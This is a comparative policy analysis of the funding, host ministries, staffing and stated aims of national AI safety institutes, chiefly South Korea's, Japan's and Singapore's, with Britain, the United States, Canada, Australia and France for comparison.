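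Those processors account for much of the gap. Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *Science Ministry Raises Next Year's AI Budget by 85 Per Cent*, reports that MSIT's budget for them will rise from 2.08 trillion won to 3.85 trillion, and its budget for training data for advanced models from 30 billion won to 800 billion. If Lee's first category includes both items in full, they account for more than three quarters of its growth. Without them, the promotion budget would still grow faster than the safety budget, and the ratio between the two would rise from about 36 to 1 in 2026 to about 55 to 1 in 2027.

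The ratio also depends on whether cybersecurity counts as AI safety. According to Jang, the draft has several security programmes:

- 70 billion won to help small businesses deal with AI-related threats;
- 55 billion won for technology to defend against AI cyberattacks;
- 50 billion won for the data and facilities to train security models;
- 7.2 billion won for research on building security into AI systems.

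Together they come to 182.2 billion won, more than six times Lee's figure for safety, so most of this money must fall outside it. Adding all of it to the safety side would lower the ratio to about 29 to 1, so a minister could report a better ratio without any new spending. But there is a good reason to leave most of it out: protecting a company from hackers who use AI is different from testing whether a model is dangerous.

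Jang also reports that MSIT's budget for research on AI safety technology will rise from 7.9 billion won to 15.2 billion, an increase of 7.3 billion. Lee's whole safety category grew by about the same amount, from roughly 20.1 billion won to 27.4 billion. If that category includes the research, as seems likely, then the other safety work, including any operating money for the institute, got no increase overall. The institute could still benefit by carrying out some of the research.

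These figures are from the government's draft budget. *Government Pours 9.4 Trillion Won Into AI* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 and kept MSIT's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, but it gives no final figure for safety. *Science Ministry's Budget Set at 29.7 Trillion Won* (Park Soo-hyung, 2026) puts the ministry's final total at 29.729 trillion won, about 81 billion more than in the draft. Even if all the extra money had gone to safety and nothing else had changed, the ratio would be about 57 to 1.

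### How the minister replied

Lee asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator, according to Edaily's *Is the Government Pressing Only the AI Accelerator?* (2026), which also reported that MSIT would announce safety measures in December. Lee used figures to question how much the government had spent on safety. The accelerator metaphor was probably aimed at the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon. Bae had written three weeks earlier that South Korea could not risk slowing AI down, and that it should press the accelerator on research and industry but have brakes that work, as Ahn Se-jun reported. Bae did not accept that the country had to choose between speed and safety.

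Bae's most specific answer on money was about a proposed cybersecurity centre rather than the safety institute. MSIT and the Korea Internet & Security Agency use AI to look for weaknesses in important computer systems, and the ministry had asked for money to run a new centre for this work. The government left it out of the draft budget. According to *Budget for AI Hacking Centre Left Out* (Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin, 2026), Bae told Lee that the centre had lost out when the government set its priorities, and promised to try to secure the centre's funding with the Assembly's help.

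Bae, the minister, was more directly involved in promoting the industry. Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party asked who had decided to spend 4.6 trillion won on an advanced domestic model. Bae replied that he had proposed it himself and that the ministry had then discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office (Seo Hyo-bin (2026), *Minister Says He Proposed the 4.6 Trillion Won Frontier AI Project*). When Park asked for the minutes of the meetings, Bae said that the project was still an idea and that some minutes were not yet in order.

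Staffing is also thin outside the institute. A week later, legislators turned to the National Information Society Agency, which helps to administer the rules on "high-impact" AI, the kind used in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. All eight people assigned to this work also had other duties, and the agency's plan set the work at about 30 per cent of their load. If that share applies to each person, the eight are equivalent to between two and three full-time staff. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *All Eight Staff for High-Impact AI Hold Other Duties*, reports that the agency's head promised to consider hiring more.

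### Six evaluators and five servers

The 27.4 billion won is for safety work across the ministry, and the institute gets only part of it. The institute's own budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won, according to figures that Lee Jung-heon, another Democratic Party legislator, obtained from MSIT and the institute (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *Major Countries Step Up AI Risk Testing, but Korea Has Only Six Safety Evaluators*). If MSIT counts that whole budget as safety and trust spending, the institute accounts for a little under half of the 20.1 billion won implied for that year.

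Lee Jung-heon argued that being under ETRI makes it harder for the institute to attract specialists and test independently, and wanted the law to give the institute control over its own budget and hiring. The figures do not show how much of the 8.9 billion won ETRI can influence, or whether ETRI charges the institute for offices and administration.

Seven people work in the office that evaluates AI safety at South Korea's institute. Six test models and one deals with law and standards. The testers have to find out whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards. *Not Too Much, Not Too Little* (Jung Jong-oh, 2026) reports that on 20 October Lee Jung-heon contrasted these six with 200 people in Britain. But the British figure covers the whole institute there, while the six don't include staff in the South Korean institute's other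 divisions. The better comparison is with Britain's technical staff, who number more than 100, still far more than South Korea's six.

The evaluators use five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented from a commercial cloud company. Lee's office doubted that these were enough to test models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or models without safeguards. Five servers would hold about 40 processors if each had eight, a common number. MSIT intends to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation processors for its advanced domestic model.

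The institute's work is also becoming more expensive. Its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Kim Dong-won in November 2026 that evaluators now have to watch an AI agent use several tools to finish a task in a simulated environment, where before they could just put fixed questions to a model and read the answers. The tasks are longer and evaluators have to repeat them, so each test takes more computing power and money. The institute has asked the government to pay for a test facility cut off from outside networks, which domestic companies could share. Kim Myuhng-joo did not expect the institute to carry out every evaluation itself, and wanted specialist companies to take over some fields.

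The prospects for funding had sounded better a year earlier. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Kim said the institute's funding would rise sharply in 2026. He said it would use the money to test more models and work more closely with groups such as the American company Scale AI. The 8.9 billion won may well include a sharp rise, but neither Yoo's report nor Lee Jung-heon's figures give the 2025 budget, so the size of any increase is unclear.

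### Singapore: a grant older than the institute

In June 2022, IMDA and the National Research Foundation promised the Digital Trust Centre 50 million Singapore dollars (S$), according to an article carried by the Economic Development Board (EDB). The grant started on 1 October, more than a year and a half before the centre became the safety institute.

The Digital Trust Centre still says that this S$50 million funds its work, which now includes AI safety. Its director, Lam Kwok Yan, planned to spend the money on training researchers and engineers, giving research grants to universities and institutes, and helping companies in Singapore adopt trust technologies. Like the Japanese institute, the centre therefore passes part of its money to other organisations.

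The grant averages S$10 million a year over the five years that Lam mentioned. The institute must receive less than that from the grant, because it also pays for the centre's other work. The centre does not say how much goes to AI safety or how many people work on it. IMDA officials also take part in the institute's work, and their salaries would come on top of the grant.

On the published terms, the centre's five years of funding started in October 2022 and end in September 2027, so the safety institute's host has less than a year of funding left. The centre's account of its funding doesn't mention a renewal or a new grant for the institute, but one may exist, since governments often announce such money separately.

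### Which ratios can be compared

Four ratios from Japan and South Korea show how much depends on the choice of items.

| Country and year | Promotion side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2027 draft | MSIT's models, computing power and data | MSIT's safety and trust programmes | 224 to 1 |
| South Korea, 2026 | MSIT's graphics processors | The institute's budget | 234 to 1 |
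| Japan, fiscal 2026 | All ministries' spending on building AI | All ministries' spending on trustworthy AI | 414 to 1 |
| Japan, fiscal 2026 | METI's domestic model project | The institute's supplementary money | 44 to 1 |

Japan's 414 and South Korea's 224 are based on different sets of spending, so they do not show that Japan neglects safety almost twice as badly. The Japanese table covers every ministry but leaves out the institute's main source of new money. The South Korean figures cover only MSIT, which according to Jang has 57 per cent of the government's AI budget. They also include action against deepfakes, which has no equivalent in the Japanese table.

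The ratios of 234 and 44 are more comparable because each divides the budget of the promoting ministry's largest AI project by the funding for the institute that ministry oversees. Relative to that project, Japan's institute gets about five times as much as the other institute. The comparison is still rough because the Japanese funding figure excludes the operating grant, which would lower the ratio if included, and includes money that the institute will pass on to AIST and companies.

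Changes within one country are easier to interpret. South Korea's ratio rose from 36 to 141 to 224, assuming that the ministry sorted its programmes the same way each year. Japan's ratio fell. The total AI budget for fiscal 2025 was 518 times the 380 million yen that the institute had received in the preceding supplementary budget, while the total for fiscal 2026 was 57 times the institute's 8.8 billion yen. The institute's funding grew much faster than total AI spending, even in the year when METI put 387.3 billion yen into a single model, but one supplementary budget does not establish a trend.

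A ratio of this kind cannot be calculated for Singapore. The S$50 million grant is meant both to build up an industry in trust technologies and to pay for research on them, so it belongs on both sides of the ratio.

Staff numbers, like the budgets, are hard to compare. Japan's 31 include administrators and people who also have jobs at IPA or RIKEN, while South Korea's six include only people who test models. Japan's institute could therefore have five times as many staff as South Korea's and still do less testing of its own, which is roughly how the Cabinet Office described it in April.

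## Does the host explain the small budgets?

A ministry that promotes industry can host a large safety institute, as one does in Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and also promotes British technology companies. According to its annual report (DSIT, 2026), the department set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million, and announced five "AI Growth Zones" to attract investment. The UK government says that UKRI, Britain's research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years and will spend part of it on DSIT's behalf.

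DSIT even meets the conditions under which Biber's theory predicts neglect. Its annual report lists six indicators for growth and four for the adoption of technology, including how many businesses use AI. For "technology you can trust", the heading that covers the institute, it lists only the share of adults who report harmful content online, which doesn't measure the institute's work. The institute has nevertheless tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a package also meant to help British AI firms grow, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

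### Hosts and budgets in other countries

The American institute has a similar host and far less money. Its host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a mission to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, according to the House Science Committee (2026). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the country's chip subsidies, and the organisation chart in a NIST budget document (2025) includes an office for chip research.

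Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) reports that this included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the American institute is now called. The centre therefore gets about 0.5 per cent of its host's budget, possibly less, because Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording as "up to" $10 million.

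Canada put its institute in the innovation ministry, with a budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). An office in the ministry handles policy and foreign relations, and other organisations do much of the research. CIFAR, a research institute, manages grants to academics, while the National Research Council carries out projects the government chooses (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Question Period Note*, 2025).

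The AI strategy that the Canadian government announced in June 2026 includes C$50 million to expand the safety institute (Digital Watch, *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*) and C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which is also responsible for the National AI Centre (Startup Daily). The institute has A$29.8 million for its first four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, told a Senate committee that the government was setting it up inside the relevant department, much like the British and Canadian institutes (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*).

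France opened its equivalent, INESIA, in February 2025, according to Murakami (2026) in *JAI-Trust*. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises steer it jointly. INESIA links existing bodies, such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computing research institute Inria, so their budgets probably cover much of its cost.

| Country | Host | Does the host promote AI? | Staff | Latest budget |
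|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Science and technology department | Yes | About 200 (September 2025) | £100 million at the start (2023); £120 million extra (October 2026) |
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Yes | About 30 (2024) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Yes | No figure | C$50 million over five years (2024); C$50 million extra (June 2026) |
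| Australia | Industry department | Yes | No figure | A$29.8 million over four years (from 2025–26) |
| France | National security secretariat and economy ministry | In part | No figure | No figure |

The staff figures come from Japan's Cabinet Office. The American one is old, and the centre was then aiming for 80 people.

At rough exchange rates, Australia's institute will average about 5 million US dollars a year, South Korea's gets about 6 million, Canada's original grant comes to about 7 million, and the American centre gets at most 10 million. South Korea's budget is not unusually small. Relative to national income, South Korea spends much more on its institute than the United States does, because the American economy is more than ten times as large.

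Britain's large budget needs explaining at least as much as South Korea's small one, because Britain is the exception. Dudley-Nicholson gives its institute's budget as $120 million a year, which would be around 80 million US dollars if the figure is in Australian dollars. Japan's supplementary budget of nearly 60 million US dollars puts its institute closer to Britain's than to the others, at least for now.

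### What the comparison can rule out

Britain's institute also has an industry-promoting host and is not small, so such a host is not enough to keep an institute small. The British case doesn't rule out the weaker claim that each institute would have more money under a different kind of host. Perhaps Britain's, for example, would have 400 staff if it belonged to the interior ministry.

The comparison cannot test that weaker claim, because every institute in it has a host involved in promotion. France comes closest to an exception, but its economy ministry helps run INESIA. The European Union's AI Office, which does the work of a safety institute, both encourages the use of AI and enforces the EU's AI law, according to Murakami.

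Funding changes within one country are better evidence because the host stays the same. Japan's institute stayed in an agency under METI while its supplementary funding rose steeply. Canada has doubled the total it has promised its institute, and Britain has increased funding for an institute that was already large. Something other than the host must explain the timing of these increases. The host could still have reduced them or restricted them to purposes it favours.

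Safety's share of AI spending also varies between industry-promoting hosts. The extra £120 million for Britain's institute is about a quarter of what the Sovereign AI Unit may spend. Canada's extra C$50 million is about 2.2 per cent of its C$2.3 billion AI strategy (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). Japan's institute received the same share of the government's AI package in late 2025. These announcements cover different periods and kinds of spending, so the match may be a coincidence.

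### Other explanations for the size of a budget

Attention from the head of government is the explanation that best fits the cases. Britain's institute grew out of a task force directly under the prime minister, and Downing Street has stayed involved. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

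In the United States, by contrast, the White House tried to cut the host's budget. It asked for $831.9 million for NIST for fiscal 2026, about $628 million less than the year before, but Congress granted more than twice the request. The White House proposed cuts to NIST again for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The proposed cuts were to NIST as a whole, so we cannot tell from them what the White House wanted for the AI centre. But they show that a host may have to fight for its own budget before it can decide how much to give an institute.

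It matters which part of AI policy the head of government focuses on. South Korea's president also takes a direct part in AI policy, but mainly to make the country a leading AI power. It would be circular to infer a leader's concern for safety from the institute's funding and then use that concern to explain the funding. Sunak's task force and summit are better evidence of his concern because they came before the institute existed.

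There is little sign that having leading AI companies in a country brings its institute more money. The United States has more of these companies than any other country and gives its centre at most $10 million. Having the developers nearby may make access easier. The American centre reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. But Britain's institute also has access agreements with the major developers, most of which are American.

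Pay and secondment rules probably affect the number of staff more than the budget. Japan's Cabinet Office noted that the British institute had hired professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI. In December 2025, a committee of Japan's governing party was still asking for the Japanese institute to be allowed to pay more than the civil service does. The government had already found the 8.8 billion yen by then, so the pay rules had not prevented a large budget, though they may well prevent the institute from spending it on experts. Even if the institute reaches its next target of 60 staff, the money would come to nearly 150 million yen per person, so most of it will have to go on things other than salaries.

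Secondments further weaken the link between an institute's budget and the size of its staff. If a ministry keeps paying the people it lends, the institute can add staff without a larger budget. The Japanese institute's headcount could therefore rise quickly without much change in its ability to hire permanent specialists.

An institute that does its own testing should need a larger budget, because it has to pay for computing power. One that cannot pay may instead write guides or fund outside researchers, as Canada's largely does. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, Britain and the United States build their own testing capacity, while Canada, South Korea and Singapore rely on open-source tools and the research community.

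The division doesn't explain the budgets well, since the American centre spends little more than the Canadian institute. South Korea may have a small budget because it chose a cheaper kind of institute, or it may have chosen that kind because money was short. Published budgets can also leave out computing power. Britain's institute has priority access to it, and if the government provides this free, the institute is better funded than its budget shows.

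An institute's age explains only part of the difference in size. The Japanese and American institutes opened only three months after Britain announced its own, and two years later both had a fraction of its staff. Australia's institute, the youngest of the group, had A$3.5 million for its first financial year. It will grow, but its permanent budget from 2029–30 is A$7.9 million a year, so the government is not planning for an institute of British size.

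There are too few countries to separate these explanations properly. Britain had a prime minister's attention, the freedom to hire from AI companies, priority access to computing power and a slight head start, all at once. Any one of these, or all of them together, could explain its lead. The prime minister's attention seems the most likely main cause, because a prime minister can also change pay rules and decide who gets computing power.

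### Who asked for more money?

If a promoting ministry neglects its institute, demands for more money would probably come from outside the ministry. In Japan, the most visible ones did. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, and the METI minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to gather people for the institute from every ministry, industry and universities, with the goal of a British-style staff of 200. The party committee published its own proposals the same day, with 60 staff as a first step. Takaichi then told Akazawa, whose ministry hosts the institute, to also develop a domestic AI model.

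These public demands can't have produced the 8.8 billion yen, because in its proposals the party urged the government to start by properly spending the supplementary budget, which already included the money. Takaichi or the party may have pressed for it privately before then, but METI may also have asked for some of it, since the ministries' bids for fiscal 2026 had included money for the institute to work on AI agents.

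The Cabinet Office's draft of April 2026 also falls short of the prime minister's goal. It would expand the institute to 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the number Takaichi asked for.

In South Korea, legislators made the public criticism, while the minister's own big proposal was for a domestic model. This fits the prediction better than the Japanese case does. But MSIT had also requested the cybersecurity centre that the government left out of the draft budget, so the obstacle to that project, at least, was outside the host ministry. It is unclear how much MSIT requested for the safety institute and whether the finance authorities cut the request.

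Outsiders have asked for more funding in other countries too. In Australia, the independent senator David Pocock complained that the institute had much less money than those in Britain and Canada, and Ayres defended its budget as a "substantial investment". In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026), a member of the Australian parliament, proposed A$100 million a year. The request to Congress for more American funding came from a coalition of advocacy groups, research organisations and companies, including the software firm Workday and an industry association. They argued that the centre would help American companies to compete, so at least some in the industry see testing as useful to them.

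Canada is a counterexample to the idea that an industry-promoting host leads to a small budget. The Logic reports that François-Philippe Champagne was the first minister to show interest in an institute there, in November 2023. He headed the innovation ministry, which now hosts the institute. The government put the first C$50 million in its budget the following April. It later presented the institute's expansion as part of the national AI strategy, alongside measures to attract investment and open markets for Canadian companies (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

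Public demands are weak evidence of who wanted the money. Legislators argue for funding in hearings, but ministries negotiate with finance officials in private, and a minister who loses that argument still has to defend the result. Ayres, for example, might have asked for three times as much. Comparing the ministries' original requests with the sums that finance officials approved would provide much better evidence.

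Japan may also provide a more direct test of whether the host explains the small budget. The Cabinet Office is considering whether to share responsibility for the institute with METI, which would require a change in the law. If the institute's regular funding then rose while METI's contribution stayed flat, that would suggest that the host had been limiting its budget. The evidence would be imperfect, because a government willing to change the law for the institute would probably have given it more money anyway.

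## How do the institutes describe their purpose?

All three institutes present AI safety partly as a way to help companies or get more people to use AI. South Korea's was the bluntest about this when it opened, though its head now talks far more about harm to the public. Japan's institute mentions innovation alongside risk in most statements of its purpose, and Singapore's shares the commercial aims of the research centre that houses it. The institutes' published work matches these statements only loosely.

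### South Korea: from competitiveness to public harm

At the opening ceremony in November 2024, Kim Myuhng-joo said that South Korea's institute would support local AI companies and not act as a regulator. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, Kim wanted it to minimise "risk factors that can hinder the firms from strengthening their global competitiveness". By that standard, a product that breaks European law would count as a risk because it could hold the company back, but harm to bystanders might not if no customer noticed it.

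Asia Business Daily reported that Kim also promised reporters that South Korean companies would face no obstacles when they expanded abroad. A week earlier, at a meeting of safety institutes in San Francisco, Kim had talked to European officials about ways to exempt these companies from some regulation when they enter the European market, which is closer to trade diplomacy than to testing.

The ministry, MSIT, described the institute's purpose more broadly that day. It wanted research on the risks of AI, including people abusing the technology or losing control of it. Asia Business Daily also listed AI systems that copy themselves, AI weapons and superintelligence among the risks. So severe risks were part of the institute's purpose from the start, even if Kim's best-known sentence was about companies.

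Korea AISI's website has the same mixture. Its home page, *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, describes the institute first as an organisation that evaluates risks and studies how to prevent them, and then as one committed to "empowering Korean AI companies to enhance their competitiveness and expand globally". *AISI Leadership* calls the institute a "sherpa", an experienced companion who deals with dangers in advance so that people can "confidently embrace AI as a reliable partner", a comparison that presupposes that people will adopt AI.

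Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* lists "Supporting Korean AI companies" as one of three missions, but the heading sounds more commercial than the work it covers. Of the five tasks under it, only safety consulting is clearly a service to companies. This consulting includes help with foreign evaluations, certification and foreign regulations, according to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*. The other four tasks are policy research, responses to national security risks, studies of how AI affects the economy and jobs, and a system for sharing safety information. The institute's organisation chart does not list company support among any section's tasks.

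By 2026 Kim's emphasis had changed. In September Kim gave a lecture on real cases of harm from AI, including its use in crime, at an event that MSIT helped to organise (Yeon Ji-an (2026), *"How Many Have to Die Before It Makes the News?"*). In the November interview with Kim Dong-won, the institute's head argued that a government that wants an AI society must give people somewhere to take their worries. The head also warned that AI can harm people who never use it, for example when someone else's agent makes a payment or deletes a file by mistake.

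The institute plans to open a portal for reports of harm, in early 2027 at the earliest. Staff would give people information or pass their case to the responsible agency. On 12 November 2026 MSIT and the institute also launched a group of 80 members of the public who report errors and dangerous behaviour by AI systems. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies concerned.

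Kim also told the interviewer that domestic testing must not add to companies' burden, and that the institute wants other countries to accept its results so that companies need not repeat the tests abroad. Kim said the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release a product or restrict a dangerous function.

The two statements had different audiences, which may account for part of the change. In 2024 Kim was speaking at a ceremony where 24 companies, universities and other bodies, including Naver and Kakao, joined the institute's consortium. Kim's concern about public harm also predates the institute. According to the website, Kim has worked on security and digital ethics for more than 30 years and introduced an early South Korean declaration on AI ethics. The wording on competitiveness is still on the website. Even so, Kim talked less about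 competitiveness in 2026 than in 2024, when Kim should have talked about it more if a promoting ministry was steadily pushing its institute towards commercial language.

### Japan: innovation and risk in the same sentence

In March 2024, a month after the Japanese institute opened, the Cabinet Office said that other countries were paying more attention to AI safety, so Japan, like Britain and the United States, had set up a body to study ways of evaluating it. This short explanation does not mention innovation.

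In its June slides, the institute described its purpose more fully. It said that Japan needed a framework that both promotes innovation and reduces risk throughout an AI system's life, and that the institute supports public and private efforts to build one. The statement begins with the hope of promoting AI's *anzen anshin na katsuyō*, which the institute translates as "safe and secure use". *Anshin* means peace of mind, so the phrase also covers how safe people feel.

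*AI Safety in Support of Japan's AI Strategy*, a talk given in October 2024 by the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is less commercial than its title suggests. Murakami began the discussion of risk with the cases of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot and a man in Japan whom police suspected of using generative AI to make ransomware. Murakami defined safety as the international standards bodies do, as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. This definition accepts some risk, so someone has to decide how much. Murakami then described the aim of AI governance as keeping risk to an acceptable minimum while getting the most value out of AI.

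METI's BRIDGE plan for the institute's new work goes further, with a diagram in which the institute's guides, tools and benchmarks lead to a rise in private investment. METI argues that Japan is not ready to deal with incidents involving advanced AI whose cause is hard to find, and that this could discourage people from using and developing it. The plan's targets only count products such as guides and data sets, so meeting them would not show whether investment had risen or harm had fallen.

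A second BRIDGE plan, for the safety of robots and other industrial AI, is intended to widen the use of AI in each industry. In it, METI wrote that Japan needs to reduce "concern" about AI risk before public and private investment can grow. The planned work deals with physical dangers, although a reassuring guide could reduce concern without reducing risk. Companies in the institute's working group will study whether a robot that carries orders in a café, or a small remotely supervised vehicle on a public road, might hit or distress people.

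Since 2024 the Japan AI Safety Institute has changed how it describes its role more than how it describes its purpose. It used to tell audiences it was not a research and development organisation. In its *AI Safety Annual Report 2025*, published in March 2026, it set itself the goal of being able to evaluate AI on its own, including whether people could misuse the most advanced models. At that time its secretariat had six teams, including one for standards and one for the use of AI. By July the institute listed three teams, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

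Daichi Saito of the Cabinet Office had described this change to the institute's industry working group in March. He expected the institute to move from writing guidelines to building tools that measure safety, and to give more weight to security.

The institute has also slightly changed its account of its own founding. In its August 2025 slides, it traced its founding to both Britain's AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on rules for generative AI that Japan launched among the G7 countries in 2023. The corresponding heading in the July 2026 slides includes only the Hiroshima talks, though this may just have been to shorten the heading.

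### Singapore: a safety institute inside a trust business

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's main statement of purpose is scientific. The institute says it will carry out the country's AI testing and evaluation and help fill gaps in global knowledge of AI safety. Further down the same page, it says its objectives align with those of the Digital Trust Centre, which are to help industry digitalise and to strengthen Singapore's position as a "trusted hub in the digital economy".

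The centre describes its own purpose in even more commercial terms. It wants to grow an industry in trust technologies, help Singapore gain a competitive edge through new intellectual property, and build prototypes with companies. The welcome message from its director, Lam Kwok Yan, does not mention AI. When the institute describes its safety work, however, it writes about the public interest, minority groups and human values.

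The commercial aims may conflict less with safety in Singapore than in Japan or South Korea. METI and MSIT fund domestic AI models and want people to buy them. Singapore's centre mainly wants to develop and sell ways to check and protect digital systems, so it gains when customers worry about unreliable AI. It would still have a reason to avoid findings that damaged the country's reputation as a safe place to do business.

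### What the institutes produced in 2025 and 2026

The table sorts the institutes' main published or announced work by type. The last row includes tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, because they concern a severe risk.

| Type of work | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides and tools for companies | Seven guides or tools, on subjects from red-teaming to data quality | Consulting on foreign rules and certification | Moonshot, an open-source tool for evaluating AI |
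| Standards and benchmarks | International and Japanese standards; benchmarks for generative AI | Plans to align test methods with other countries | Translation of local safety benchmarks, with Japan |
| Tests of models and systems | Joint tests with foreign institutes | Tests of government-backed models; checks for Kakao and the National Assembly; agent tests with Singapore | Agent tests in several languages; data leaks, with South Korea; AI "judges", with Canada |
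| Severe risks | Tests of models' ability to write attack code | Research planned on AI that might not follow human values | None listed |

Much of the work listed by Japan's institute is help for companies. According to its annual report, the institute revised its evaluation and red-teaming guides in March 2025 and published a short introduction to both. It later added guides to data quality and to handling AI incidents. The incident guide covers how companies can limit the damage from AI failures, on the assumption that some will happen. Companies had struggled to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released a free testing tool with data sets. About ten companies then joined a task force to discuss improvements to the tool.

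The guide for chief AI officers is the hardest to explain as safety work. It covers how companies can appoint an executive in charge of AI, and is meant to help them get the highest return on their investment while reducing risk. The standards work also has a commercial side. Staff helped draft two Japanese industrial standards and took part in the international committee on AI standards, but the institute studied certification to find a "winning" strategy for Japan.

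The benchmark project, JAI-Trust, is more directly about what models do. Its eight groups cover bias, false information, harm from conversations with AI, risks in particular fields, leaks of private data, security, agents, and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Nearly 500 people attended or watched its event in May 2026, according to Kanehiro Akinai's *Japanese and South Korean AI Safety Bodies Hold First Joint Technical Meeting* (2026).

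The annual report of March 2026 lists no test that the institute ran alone of how well a model can attack computer systems, but by October the institute had published one. According to Akinai, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, averaged 2.80 out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute judged the downloadable models' ability to develop attack code to be "limited". On 30 October it published a test of the next version, GLM-5.3, whose ability to develop such code was more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *China's Open AI Model GLM-5.3 More Than Doubles Its Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026).

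Britain's institute has tracked this kind of ability since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The British institute's host also promotes technology companies, so it is hard to blame Japan's late start on having such a host. The weak staffing and budget that METI described in its BRIDGE plan are a simpler explanation.

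South Korea's institute has done less for companies than its early statements implied. The achievements Kim listed in November 2026 were mostly tests. The institute had evaluated models in the ministry's programme for domestic AI, helped to check systems before Kakao and the National Assembly used them, and studied the safety of agents with Singapore. At a workshop in October, its staff also showed their Japanese counterparts how they red-team models that handle more than text. Checking a product before its release helps the company that makes it, but can also reveal problems the company would prefer not to find.

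Most of the research on severe risks has been promised but not yet delivered. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research* lists work on long-term risks from advanced AI and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act according to human values. Kim's list of achievements included no results from this research. It may be under way, since such work takes longer than a test, and an institute with six evaluators has to choose what to work on.

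Singapore's institute tests more for everyday failures than for catastrophes. For example, it worked with Canada to study whether AI models that grade other models' answers are consistent across languages. It also studies "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to a machine. None of the three institutes lists a published test of whether a model could escape human control, although MSIT mentioned loss of control as a risk on the day South Korea's institute opened.

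An institute's stated purpose is a poor guide to what its staff do. The institute with the most commercial slogan has mainly tested AI systems, and the one whose stated aim is to balance innovation and risk has mainly written documents for companies.

### Is adoption a distraction or a fair aim?

The commercial language could mean that the ministries have shaped safety work to help sell AI. The clearest evidence is in METI's two BRIDGE plans, where safety work is a means to more investment and wider use. Officials who think this way would naturally focus on the risks that worry buyers. They might also be satisfied once people stop worrying, even if the product is no safer.

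Getting more people to use AI is a legitimate aim for a government, and Japan has reason to pursue it. Saito's slides show that 27 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70 per cent in the United States. Among companies the figures were 55 and 91 per cent. Japanese companies were also more anxious about the risks than American or German ones. Good tests could remove any unfounded anxiety and show companies what to fix where their concerns are justified.

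The same slides weaken the trust argument for individuals. Of the people in Japan who did not use generative AI, about 40 per cent had no need for it and 39 per cent did not know how to use it. Fewer than 4 per cent were put off by worries about data leaks, security or safety, and a better safety guide would not persuade many of the others. The argument is much stronger for businesses, the main readers of the institute's guides.

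Friendly language can also win companies' cooperation, which the institutes cannot compel. More than 30 organisations joined the subgroups of Japan's working group, and South Korea's consortium had 24 founding members. Some companies may see testing as a business in itself. For *AI Gets a "Stress Test" Too*, Jung Hyun-jung (2026) visited the South Korean institute and a private testing company, Selectstar, and described the trustworthiness of AI as a new field of competition. But membership figures are weak evidence of how much companies let the institutes test, and Kim still counts access to unreleased models among the main problems.

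The two aims diverge when AI harms someone who is not a customer. A company that fears a data leak can refuse to buy a product, but someone who loses money because of a stranger's AI agent has no such choice, and the loss may not reduce sales. Economists call such harms externalities, and an institute that worked only to win customers' trust would tend to miss them. This is why Kim's remark about people who never use AI is important, and why a portal open to the public is a useful addition to consulting for companies.

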